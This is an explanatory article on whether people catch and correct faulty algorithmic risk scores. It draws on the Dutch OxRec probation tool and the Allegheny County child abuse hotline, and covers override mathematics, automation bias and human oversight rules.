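# Can people correct wrong algorithmic risk scores? Human-machine complementarity in risk assessment

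## What is a misestimated risk score, and who is expected to catch it?

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded data, that estimates the chance of a bad outcome, such as a defendant reoffending or a patient soon returning to hospital. Courts, probation services, child protection agencies and hospitals give these scores to their staff and usually leave the final decision to a person. They use the scores because statistical models have outperformed experts at many prediction tasks. They keep a person in the process partly to guard against mistakes, assuming that a judge or caseworker who knows the case will notice when the score is wrong. Research on human-machine complementarity examines whether a person and a model together do better than either alone. The answer depends heavily on what people do when the score is wrong.

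### From records to a recommendation

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, shows how such a score comes about. The three Dutch probation organisations began using it in 2018 to estimate the chance that a suspect or convicted person would reoffend within two years. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) examined the tool, including its program code, in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), so more than usual is publicly known about how it works and what is wrong with it.

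A probation worker collects information about the person's work, housing and attitudes, then fills in the OxRec questions on topics such as drug misuse, income and the neighbourhood. Each answer has a weight that the developers estimated from past cases. In the formula for general reoffending, misusing drugs should have a weight of 0.571, which raises the estimate, and not misusing them should have a weight of zero. The software combines the weights into a percentage and assigns it to a risk band. For general reoffending, 30% to 50% is medium risk and anything above that is high. For violent reoffending, the high band starts at 30%.

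The percentage and the band both go automatically into the report for the prosecutor and the court. The worker sees them and must immediately enter a final judgement of the risk. The band is in effect a recommendation. The worker may adopt it or depart from it with reasons, which is called an override. The judge decides the sentence and may or may not follow the worker's advice.

Some agencies tie a threshold directly to an action. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the child abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there see a rank from 1 to 20, and in the riskiest cases they need a supervisor's approval to close a report without an investigation.

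### Ways for a score to be wrong

A risk score is misestimated when it differs from the score the model would give with correct inputs, or from the risk a sound model would estimate. OxRec illustrates nearly every way this can happen.

The first kind of error is a plain programming mistake. The Dutch software swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, so estimates were too low for detainees and too high for everybody else. The weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571. Another fault classed anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, so the swap happened to give these people the right formula. These faults dated from 2018. The inspectorate estimated their effect by computing scores for every possible combination of answers, with and without the software faults and some design problems. About 21% of the results for general reoffending were in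 the wrong risk band (14.4% too low and 6.7% too high), as were about 6% of those for violent reoffending. These are shares of simulated profiles, and the shares among real suspects may differ. Many errors were also invisible because they didn't change the band. For example, a score of 35% that should have been 37% is still "medium".

A correct formula can produce a wrong score if its inputs are wrong. In Allegheny County, database queries returned zeros where the records held other values, and the hotline tool computed scores from those zeros. The people using a tool can also define a variable differently from its developers. OxRec's developers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch services also counted volunteering and looking after one's own children. The inspectorate found altered definitions for eleven of thirteen variables.

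A score can also be wrong because the model never receives a relevant fact. The original OxRec gave a higher estimate to people with a severe mental illness such as psychosis. The Dutch version had no field for severe mental illness and computed every score as if the person had none. Its estimate for a man with psychosis was therefore too low, and his probation worker might well know about the illness. Information about a case that the decision-maker has and the model lacks is usually called private information.

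The weights came from Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch services also applied them to suspects and to people who had never been in prison. When the developers tested the tool on Dutch probation clients, its estimates were too high. They lowered all the estimates by the same rule and kept the Swedish weights. The tool was also worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who did not. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme mismatch between the population a tool was built on and the one it is used on. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions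 about detention before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from some 300 American jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. Cutoffs that suited the original population therefore put too many people in jail in those places.

This kind of misfit can affect one group within a population even when the score looks accurate on average. But unequal error rates between groups do not prove that there is a misfit. Wang and colleagues cite the mathematical result that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score whose percentages are right for both cannot also give both the same rate of false alarms.

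Finally, a model may be good at predicting the wrong thing. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers of pretrial tools train them on substitutes such as arrests. Where police watch Black residents more closely, a tool that predicts arrests accurately will still give biased estimates of offending. Wang and colleagues also describe a hospital model that learned that patients with asthma had a low risk of readmission. Their risk was low because doctors tended to put them in intensive care, so it would have been dangerous to use the score to decide who could safely receive less care.

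Some of these faults are much easier for a reviewer to notice than others. A probation worker may well find a low risk percentage odd for a client with psychosis. Hardly anyone could tell from a single file that formulas had been swapped, especially when users can't see the weights, as in the Dutch version of the software.

### Bad luck, and outcomes nobody sees

If a sound model puts a man's risk of reoffending at 10% and he reoffends, the score was still right. The model is well calibrated, meaning that its percentages match actual frequencies, if about ten of every hundred people with that score reoffend. A worker who had rated the man "high" on a hunch would not have corrected an error, even though the man reoffended. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that forecasts of human behaviour carry some uncertainty that neither people nor models can remove.

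The outcome of a single case therefore cannot show whether its score was wrong. Researchers can instead recompute the score from corrected inputs or compare predictions with outcomes across many cases. If only ten in a hundred people with a score of 20% reoffend, the model overestimates that group's risk.

The comparison across cases suffers from selective labels, meaning that outcomes can be observed only for cases that received a certain decision. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have offended if released. Similarly, a lender sees defaults only among applicants who got a loan. Judges release the defendants they think are safer, perhaps for reasons that appear in no database, so how often those defendants reoffend is a poor guide to what the detained would have done.

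### Names for what people do with a score

A suspect's correct OxRec estimate might be 54%, which is high, while the displayed estimate is 47%, which is medium. If the worker accepts "medium" and therefore leaves out a treatment condition that the man's risk called for, she commits an error of omission, which means failing to act on a risky case because the score was too low. If the displayed score is instead too high and she recommends a location ban that the case did not warrant, she commits an error of commission. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later version of the Allegheny study, uses the term "corrective override" for departing from the recommendation when the score was wrong.

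Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice despite available information that it is wrong. The worker shows it if she copies "medium" even though the man's psychiatric file is open on her desk. Someone who follows a wrong score with no means of knowing better has made a mistake, but has not shown automation bias. Anchoring is a milder influence, in which seeing a number pulls a person's own estimate towards it. For example, a worker who would have said 60% unprompted says 50% after reading 47%. The inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring in the Dutch software because it showed workers the result immediately before they entered their judgement.

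Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. If a worker sees OxRec give a low score to a man who soon reoffends, and disregards the tool from then on, she is discarding useful information because of an error that may have been bad luck. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that the two tendencies come largely from separate literatures. Researchers documented automation bias mostly in cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a person could in principle check the correct answer. They found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where nobody can check the answer when the forecast is made. Risk assessment is forecasting, but some of the inputs to a score are checkable facts, so one might expect both tendencies.

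Augmentation means that a person with the score does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the person with the score does better than both the person alone and the score alone. If caseworkers judge 60 of 100 cases correctly by themselves, the score gets 70 right, and caseworkers who see the score get 66 right, that is augmentation, but the agency would have made fewer mistakes by always following the score. Caseworkers who see the score would have to get at least 71 right for there to be complementarity.

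### The reviewer in law, and the dispute

Many rules, most prominently Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, rest on the assumption that a human reviewer will catch errors. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must deliver it so that the people who oversee it can detect anomalies and malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". These requirements cover the system's design and the overseer's position, but the article sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch.

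The duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product law. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in service comply, and the inspectorate gives that date for OxRec.

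Ben Green thinks such rules rest on a mistake. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen insist on human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He reads this research as showing that people, including professionals, are bad at judging the quality of a prediction. They discount accurate advice, rely on inaccurate advice, and usually make things worse when they override. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify, which weakens the case for a law that relies on awareness. The structure of oversight gives another reason to expect trouble, because agencies adopt a model that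 predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

Green's second complaint is that the rules let an agency defend a doubtful tool by pointing to the human in the loop, and blame that human when something goes wrong. He cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to consult the risk tool COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change any decision. He would keep people in the process, but he wants agencies to show that the proposed form of oversight works before they adopt a tool, and to submit that evidence to public review.

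Dutch probation offices faced a similar tension. Training material allowed workers to depart from OxRec, but a training podcast described their own judgement as about as reliable as tossing a coin. In 2023 and 2024, workers' final judgement agreed with the tool in 78% of cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from Allegheny County, where hotline workers followed the recommendation less often when the score on their screen was miscalculated. They argue that the freedom to contradict the tool protected families from some of its mistakes, and that designers should strengthen that freedom because technical faults will always occur and every statistical model errs. Green cites the study as an exception to most of the evidence. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* raises a different objection to relying on reviewers, which is that they may have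 goals of their own. A reviewer who overrides a score because she disagrees with the agency's policy is not correcting an error in the score, and in the paper's illustration on a benchmark dataset, even a few such interventions had a large effect.

Both camps could be right about their own evidence, because they are partly making different claims. Suppose a caseworker handles 100 scores, ten of them wrong. She overrides eight of the ten wrong scores and 20 of the 90 sound ones, so she is much more likely to override a wrong score (80%) than a sound one (22%). Yet 20 of her 28 overrides are of sound scores, and whether her overrides improve decisions overall depends on how much harm the eight prevented and the 20 caused. Even if they do improve decisions, that doesn't show whether she decides better with the score than she would have without it.

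Evidence on any of this requires a record of what people saw, what they should have seen and what they decided. Much of this is unavailable for OxRec. The services paused the tool on 12 February 2026, according to *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a parliamentary question and answer. Struijs, a member of parliament, asked whether the faulty tool had led to wrong decisions. Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied that nobody can establish this in retrospect because the advice always rested on a human judgement, which cannot be reconstructed afterwards.

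## When does departing from a score improve decisions?

Dutch probation workers departed from OxRec in about 22% of cases, and nobody can now say whether they were right to. But we can work out what conditions such departures must meet to do more good than harm. The argument goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. Meehl favoured the formulas, but he gave his opponents a famous counterexample. Suppose an equation gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can predict better than the equation, and should depart from it, because broken legs are too rare for the equation to include.

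The example is a good argument for leaving the last word to a person, but Meehl thought that people abused it. In a 1989 article in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and so spoil more predictions than they correct. They conceded that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might gain an advantage, but nobody had studied this properly.

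Their scepticism rested on a large literature. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) gathered 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction, on matters from medical diagnosis to parole violation. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the person in eight, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. In a study from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from an interview, a personality inventory, several tests and an eight-page form, as well as the two numbers in the equation. Their predictions were about as accurate as the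 equation's for women and less accurate for men. The eight studies that favoured the clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not name a field where broken-leg cases are frequent.

These studies compare people predicting alone with formulas predicting alone, so they don't show what a clinician does when she can see the formula's prediction. Grove and Meehl also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict hard cases while the formula had to predict every case. This made the comparison fair, but it left out the kind of clinician the broken-leg argument is about, one who gives a judgment only when she is sure.

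### How selective a person has to be

Take a decision with two options, such as investigating a report or closing it. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the chance that a person overrides a wrong one, and *f* the chance that she overrides a right one. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation repairs the decision and overriding a right one spoils it. The share of correct decisions therefore changes by

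*h*(1 − *a*) − *fa*,

and overrides help only if

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The left side is how many times as likely she is to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The right side is the odds that a recommendation is right. Suppose *h* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.1, so she is four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation. If 80% of 1,000 recommendations are right, she corrects 80 of the 200 wrong ones and spoils 80 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy doesn't change. If 90% are right, she corrects 40 and spoils 90.

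| Recommendations that are right | Decisions repaired | Decisions spoiled | Correct after overrides | *h*/*f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 70 | 75% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 40 | 90 | 85% | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 95 | 87.5% | 19 |

The ratio of *h* to *f* needed for overrides to help rises steeply as models improve. In this example, an agency that buys a better model still makes better decisions, but overrides that used to help now cancel part of the gain, even though staff can still tell wrong scores from right ones as well as before. Finding that *h* is larger than *f* therefore does not by itself show that people improve decisions. The caseworker in the earlier example, with override rates of 80% and 22%, had a ratio of 3.6 but needed 9. Equivalently, overrides improve decisions only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong,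 which is often easier to check in real records.

Improving on a score by overriding it is harder when the score is a forecast, because some recommendations turn out wrong through bad luck. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations fail to match what later happened, 70 through bad luck and 30 through errors in the score that a careful reader could spot. Suppose too that the reader spots and overrides all 30. She can't tell the 70 unlucky cases from the 900 right ones, so she overrides both at the same rate. Her overrides then correct more recommendations than they spoil only if that rate stays below about 3.6%.

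### When one mistake is worse than the other

The calculation so far gives a needless investigation the same weight as a missed case of abuse. If an agency considers the missed case five times as bad, the ratio a worker needs to justify changing "close" to "investigate" falls to a fifth of what it was. When 90% of "close" recommendations are right, it falls from 9 to 1.8, which the worker in the example easily exceeds. Changing "investigate" to "close" requires a ratio five times as high as when the two errors have equal weight.

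An agency may already have accounted for this by setting a low threshold for investigation. Nearly all its "close" recommendations will then be right, perhaps 98% of them, and the bar for overriding them is back up at 9.8. A worker who makes her own allowance for the harm of missing a case then counts that harm twice, because the threshold already reflects it.

Hospital data show how much depends on the harm done by each kind of error. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors admitted 86% of them, but only about 42% of the patients needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned within 30 days of being sent home. If those were the patients who should have been admitted, the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who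 scored above 7 on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk from nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, would have been right 79% of the time.

But the doctors sent home only about 1% of the patients who needed admission, and that rule would have sent home 27%. Per 1,000 patients, it would have avoided some 350 needless admissions but missed about 110 more patients who needed admission. The doctors' decisions were better if a missed patient is more than roughly three times as bad as a needless admission, and few doctors would put the ratio lower. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone who scored above 1, would have missed about 2% of the patients in need and been right 60% of the time, so the doctors' advantage over the first rule came mostly from its badly chosen threshold.

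### Adding a fact to a score

A broken leg overturns the prediction, but most private information should only shift it. Suppose a probation worker has a client with a score of 20% and learns that the client has just lost his home, which is three times as common among people who reoffend as among people who don't. Of 1,000 clients with his score, 200 reoffend. If 30% of these 200 and 10% of the other 800 have just lost their homes, that makes 60 and 80 people. So 60 of the 140 clients who have just lost their homes reoffend, or about 43%.

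The same calculation is quicker in odds. A risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 4, or 43%. If the equation gave the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema, the odds were 9 to 1. If a fresh fracture is, say, 200 times rarer among people who go to the cinema than among those who stay at home, the odds fall to 9 to 200, or about 4%. The broken leg is special because of the size of that multiplier. A worker who remembers two striking cases of homeless clients who reoffended can easily treat a multiplier of three as if it were 200.

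She can also count the fact twice. If the model already uses housing as an input, the 20% is the risk of people who have lost their homes and resemble the client in other recorded ways. The right estimate is still 20%, and raising it to 43% introduces an error. This could easily happen with OxRec. The original tool took account of severe mental illness, but the Dutch version did not. A worker who raises her estimate for a client with psychosis therefore corrects the Dutch score, but would be counting the illness twice if she used the original. She can tell that the Dutch version omits psychosis because she fills in the questions herself. Where software draws the inputs from databases, staff may not be able to tell what the score already includes.

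A model without housing data may still partly account for the loss of a home if it includes income and drug misuse, which tend to accompany it. Among people with the same score, those who reoffend might then be only 1.5 times as likely to have lost their homes as those who don't, and the right estimate would be 27%. The correct multiplier is always the one among cases with the same score. Nobody learns that number from ordinary experience, so an agency would have to estimate it from records.

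### What theory rules out

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when a person and a model together can outperform either alone. They sort cases into types. For each type, they assume that the average error of the person using the model lies between the person's error alone and the model's error alone, and depends only on those two errors.

Complementarity is then impossible if either the person or the model is at least as good as the other on every type of case, because mixing in the weaker one can't help. It is also impossible if the person gives the model the same weight in every case, because their combined average error is then a weighted average of their separate average errors, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

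In their illustration, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the model by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, here called A and B.

| Situation | Doctor's error, A / B | Model's error, A / B | Weight on doctor's own view, A / B | Average error together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the wrong places | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 90% / 10% | 0.79 |
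| Trust in better places | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 25% / 75% | 0.53 |
| Same trust, strengths further apart | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 25% / 75% | 0.45 |

A doctor who trusts herself mainly on the patients she is bad at does worse than she would have done without the model. Better-placed trust brings her close to the model, but she beats it only when the two also differ more in what they are good at. For a model that is better on average, the general condition is that

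(person's average error − model's average error) × average weight on the person

must be smaller than the covariance between that weight and the amount by which the model's error exceeds the person's. In words, she must lean on her own view mostly where the model is comparatively weak, and by enough to make up for being worse on average. In the last row of the table the product is 0.125 and the covariance 0.175. The difference of 0.05 is exactly the margin by which the pair beats the model. In the middle row the covariance is only 0.1.

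Donahue and colleagues prove that in this setting, whenever a person and an algorithm together have a lower average error than either alone, some type of case has an error at least as high as with the person alone. In the last row, the average error for type B patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 when she uses the model. If the types coincide with ethnic groups or neighbourhoods, a lower average error overall can be unjust to some of them.

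The assumption that the pair's error lies between the person's error and the model's excludes one way to improve. If the person and the model make independent mistakes, the average of their estimates can be better than either estimate alone, even within a single type. But independence is hard to achieve when the person has seen the model's estimate.

An agency cannot safely use a fixed rule, such as averaging the person's and the model's percentages or following whoever is more confident, to avoid working out whom to trust in which cases. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any such rule will be less accurate in some situations than the worse of the two, unless it always follows the same one. This is true even if the person and the model are both perfectly calibrated.

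A hypothetical example shows why. A judge and a model each assess 1,000 defendants, and each gives half of them an 80% risk of reoffending and half a 40% risk. Both give 80% to the same 400 people, all of whom reoffend, and 40% to another 400, half of whom reoffend. They disagree about the remaining 200, none of whom reoffend. Each is well calibrated, since 400 of the 500 people they put at 80% reoffend, as do 200 of the 500 they put at 40%. If a risk above 50% counts as a prediction that someone will reoffend, each is right about 700 people. Averaging their percentages puts the 200 disputed defendants at 60%, so the averaged prediction is wrong about all of them and right about only 600 people overall. Following the more confident of the two gives the same result.

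Calibration shows how often the judge's 80% predictions come true overall, but not how often they come true when the model has predicted 40%. Someone with records of past disagreements would have learned to predict "will not reoffend" for the disputed group and been right about 800 people. Peng and colleagues name independence and such data on joint behaviour as the conditions under which other methods of combining predictions succeed.

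They also find one exception that needs no data. A calibrated person who is completely certain can safely override the model, because the model's estimate can't change a probability of zero or one. Being 95% sure is not enough for a guarantee. They suggest that one party could decide and the other step in only for obvious mistakes, which is roughly what Meehl would have allowed. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining usually fails. It also covers only rules that use the percentages alone, while a caseworker has the file as well.

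### Testing whether experts know more than the model

Before relying on overrides, an agency would want to know whether its staff have useful information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's is not enough to tell, because someone may have such information and still predict badly. Alur and colleagues designed a test of this for the emergency-room data. They paired patients with identical values for all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, then swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors had no useful information beyond those inputs, swapping should reduce the number of errors about as often as it increases it.

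A swap would have added errors in 42 of 1,000 identical pairs, removed them in two, and made no difference in the rest. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The doctors evidently knew things that no model could extract from the nine inputs. For example, they may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, and the hospital's records may too, but a doctor can ask the patient.

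The test establishes that the information exists but provides little evidence of how useful it is, since only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were relevant to the question. The result may also be partly circular, because being in hospital makes it easier to receive urgent treatment. That risk is probably modest, since specialists rather than the admitting doctors usually decided on that treatment, and the researchers counted patients who returned after being sent home.

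Finding out which patients benefit from the doctor's knowledge is harder. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of members. Testing each group separately would turn up many differences by chance. They therefore use larger groups within which no model from a chosen family can predict the outcome any further. For a family of simple decision trees, seven such groups were enough. Within each group, they use the doctors' past decisions to estimate the outcome. They prove that this reduces mean squared error, compared with any model in the family, by at least four times the square of the covariance between the doctors' decisions and the outcome, apart from a small tolerance. Where the doctors add nothing, the covariance is zero and their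 decisions don't affect the estimate.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the idea to chest X-rays. The study compared three radiologists with eight leading models at detecting collapsed lungs in 500 images, taking the majority verdict of five other radiologists as the truth. On average, the radiologists were no better than the models. But in the 148 images (nearly 30%) where all eight models reported a collapse, the radiologists could still separate some healthy patients from sick ones.

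The three radiologists would probably not have improved decisions by overriding the models on those images. The published rates correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it, so the models were right about 72% of the group, and *h*/*f* had to exceed 2.5 for overrides to increase the number of correct decisions. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients and wrongly cleared 17 sick ones, for a net gain of one correct decision. Another also gained one, and the third lost nine. Missing a collapsed lung is presumably worse than a false alarm, so none of the three should have been free to override the models. Their readings were still informative, though too weak to reverse the decision, as is typical of private information. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance of one fell from 72% to 49%, which might justify a second scan.

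### Which errors a person could notice

*h* can be high only if workers can notice the errors, and faults like the swapped formulas in the Dutch software can't be seen in an individual case. A technician with the published weights could have found the swap by calculating a few scores by hand. The altered definitions were, if anything, harder for workers to catch, because a worker who recorded volunteering as employment was following her own service's instructions.

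One worker's experience also can't reveal that a tool is badly calibrated for the local population. Suppose she supervises 40 clients with a score of 40%, and their true risk is 30%. She expects 16 to reoffend, and two years later about 12 have, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agency with 4,000 such clients would expect 1,600 to reoffend and see about 1,200, and would almost certainly notice the difference.

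Staff are better placed to correct a score when the model predicts the wrong thing, because they know what their job is. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, examined a child abuse hotline whose tool estimates the chance that a child will end up in foster care. Many children at risk need help that doesn't involve removing them from home, so a low score can be accurate about removal but misleading about risk. The researchers found cases that call workers consistently treated as high risk but that models of removal missed. They warn that this consistency may come from shared prejudice rather than expertise, and that nobody can tell which from the data alone. An evaluator who uses removal as the measure of correctness would count every override in these cases as a mistake, so the values of *a*, *h* and *f* depend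 on what the evaluator accepts as the right answer.

Departing from a score is most likely to improve a decision when the person knows a fact that the model lacks or has wrong. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied over 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted many simple formulas to each magistrate's decisions and identified the decisions that none of the well-fitting formulas could reproduce. These made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers then read the hearing records and charging forms for a sample of them. Each sampled decision traced back to a data-entry error, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

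Any model trained on that database would have the same gaps. But the researchers did not check whether the unusual decisions turned out well, and some of their other results weaken the case for discretion. Different magistrates reached the same ruling on similar cases only about 55% of the time, and two of them disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. That disagreement seems to reflect different policies more than different knowledge.

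Wrong inputs are probably the easiest errors to notice if the person can see the underlying records. A hotline worker reading about a family's many earlier referrals may find a very low score implausible even if she doesn't know that a database query returned zeros. She would still have to guess the correct score.

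## Did hotline workers correct the wrong scores shown in Allegheny County?

The example of a hotline worker who finds a very low score implausible is close to a real case. From August 2016 to December 2017, the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its staff thousands of miscalculated scores. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Nobody can make this comparison for OxRec. The workers clearly did not follow the wrong scores blindly. It is harder to establish whether they corrected the errors, because people who pay little attention to a score also avoid most of the mistakes it would cause.

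### The tool and its fault

Hotline staff either send a report of possible abuse or neglect to an investigator, which they call screening in, or close it. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those about bodily injury or sexual abuse. For most of the others, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Its first version combined two models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. The placement model estimated the chance that a child would go into foster care within two years of an investigation. The re-referral model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the agency closed the report.

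Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screen showed only the highest score. If a boy scored 17 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and his sister scored 9 for both, staff saw 17. A placement score of 18 or more for any child also produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but staff could still close a flagged report if a supervisor approved.

A call worker gathered information and recommended a decision before running the tool, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). The supervisor saw both the recommendation and the score, and made the final decision.

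The faulty database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. The researchers later recomputed the scores from corrected data. The recomputed number is the assessed score, and the number on the screen at the time is the shown score. The two could also differ simply because records change as a case develops. For example, the alleged perpetrator may turn out to be someone else.

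Fogliato and colleagues give the counts for the 10,946 reports in their 2022 analysis that had a score and left staff a choice.

| | Shown score too low | Shown score right | Shown score too high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag due and shown | 333 | 498 | 60 | 891 |
| Flag due but missing | 1,682 | 223 | 53 | 1,958 |
| Flag shown by mistake | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
| No flag due, none shown | 3,820 | 1,730 | 2,506 | 8,056 |
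| Total | 5,836 | 2,458 | 2,652 | 10,946 |

Only 22% of reports had exactly the right score, and more than half had one that was too low. Most of the errors were small, and only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points. The errors in flags were worse. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 69% did not get one, though mistaken flags were rare. A report could lack its flag even when the score shown was right, because that score might come from the re-referral model, while only the placement model produced flags.

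### Two versions of the evidence

In their 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from the period of the fault. They grouped the reports by shown score and checked whether staff treated the wrongly scored ones differently. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff also investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest shown scores. Among reports that should have been flagged, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

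The pattern was weaker for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The researchers concluded that workers avoided errors of commission as well as errors of omission, even though closing a flagged report took extra effort. Below the highest range of scores, however, staff treated reports with overestimated scores much like correctly scored ones.

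Two years later the same researchers replaced these comparisons with a regression on 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from after. It estimates the odds of an investigation based on the assessed score, whether a flag was due and whether the tool was in use, controlling for the month, the individual worker and the type of allegation. It also estimates how much the odds changed when the shown score was too low or too high, or when a flag was wrongly missing or wrongly present. The researchers ran the same regression on the 14,263 reports that staff had investigated, to see how often the agency then offered services to the family or reopened an earlier case. They treat either outcome as a sign that the investigation was justified.

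The table converts their main estimates into odds ratios. Each ratio compares reports with a wrong score displayed to reports with the same assessed score and a correct display, so 1 means no difference.

| Error on the screen | Odds of an investigation | Odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Score too high | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Score too low and flag missing | 1.4 | 3.1 |
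| Score too high and flag shown by mistake | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Staff were more likely to investigate a family whose displayed score was too low than a family with the same assessed score displayed correctly. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high (a coefficient of 0.530 in log-odds), which would raise a 50% chance to 63%. Investigations of underestimated families were also more likely to lead to something (a coefficient of 1.015). Fogliato and colleagues conclude that workers avoided errors of omission by drawing on other information.

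The claim about errors of commission became much weaker between the two versions. In 2020, the researchers presented the 57% as evidence that workers resisted mistaken flags. But with only the 41 cases counted in 2022, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, a range that includes the 66% for all flagged reports. In the regression, a mistaken flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation, and the investigations that followed seldom led to services. Neither estimate met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance (a 1% risk of a chance finding), though the first would pass the usual 5% threshold. The researchers now describe a slight tendency towards automation bias where a flag appeared.

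The two results are compatible, because workers may have investigated wrongly flagged families less often than rightly flagged ones but more often than they would have without the flag. If so, they only partly resisted the mistaken flags. They also distinguished only weakly between mistaken and correct flags, closing 43% of the reports with a mistaken flag and about a third of those with a correct one. The ratio of these rates is roughly 1.3, but the override condition from the previous section requires about 22 if every correct flag deserved an investigation.

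In its summary of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites the fault as evidence that staff use the tool without relying on it too much. The summary draws on the 2020 paper and does not mention the later result about flags.

### Correcting a score and ignoring it

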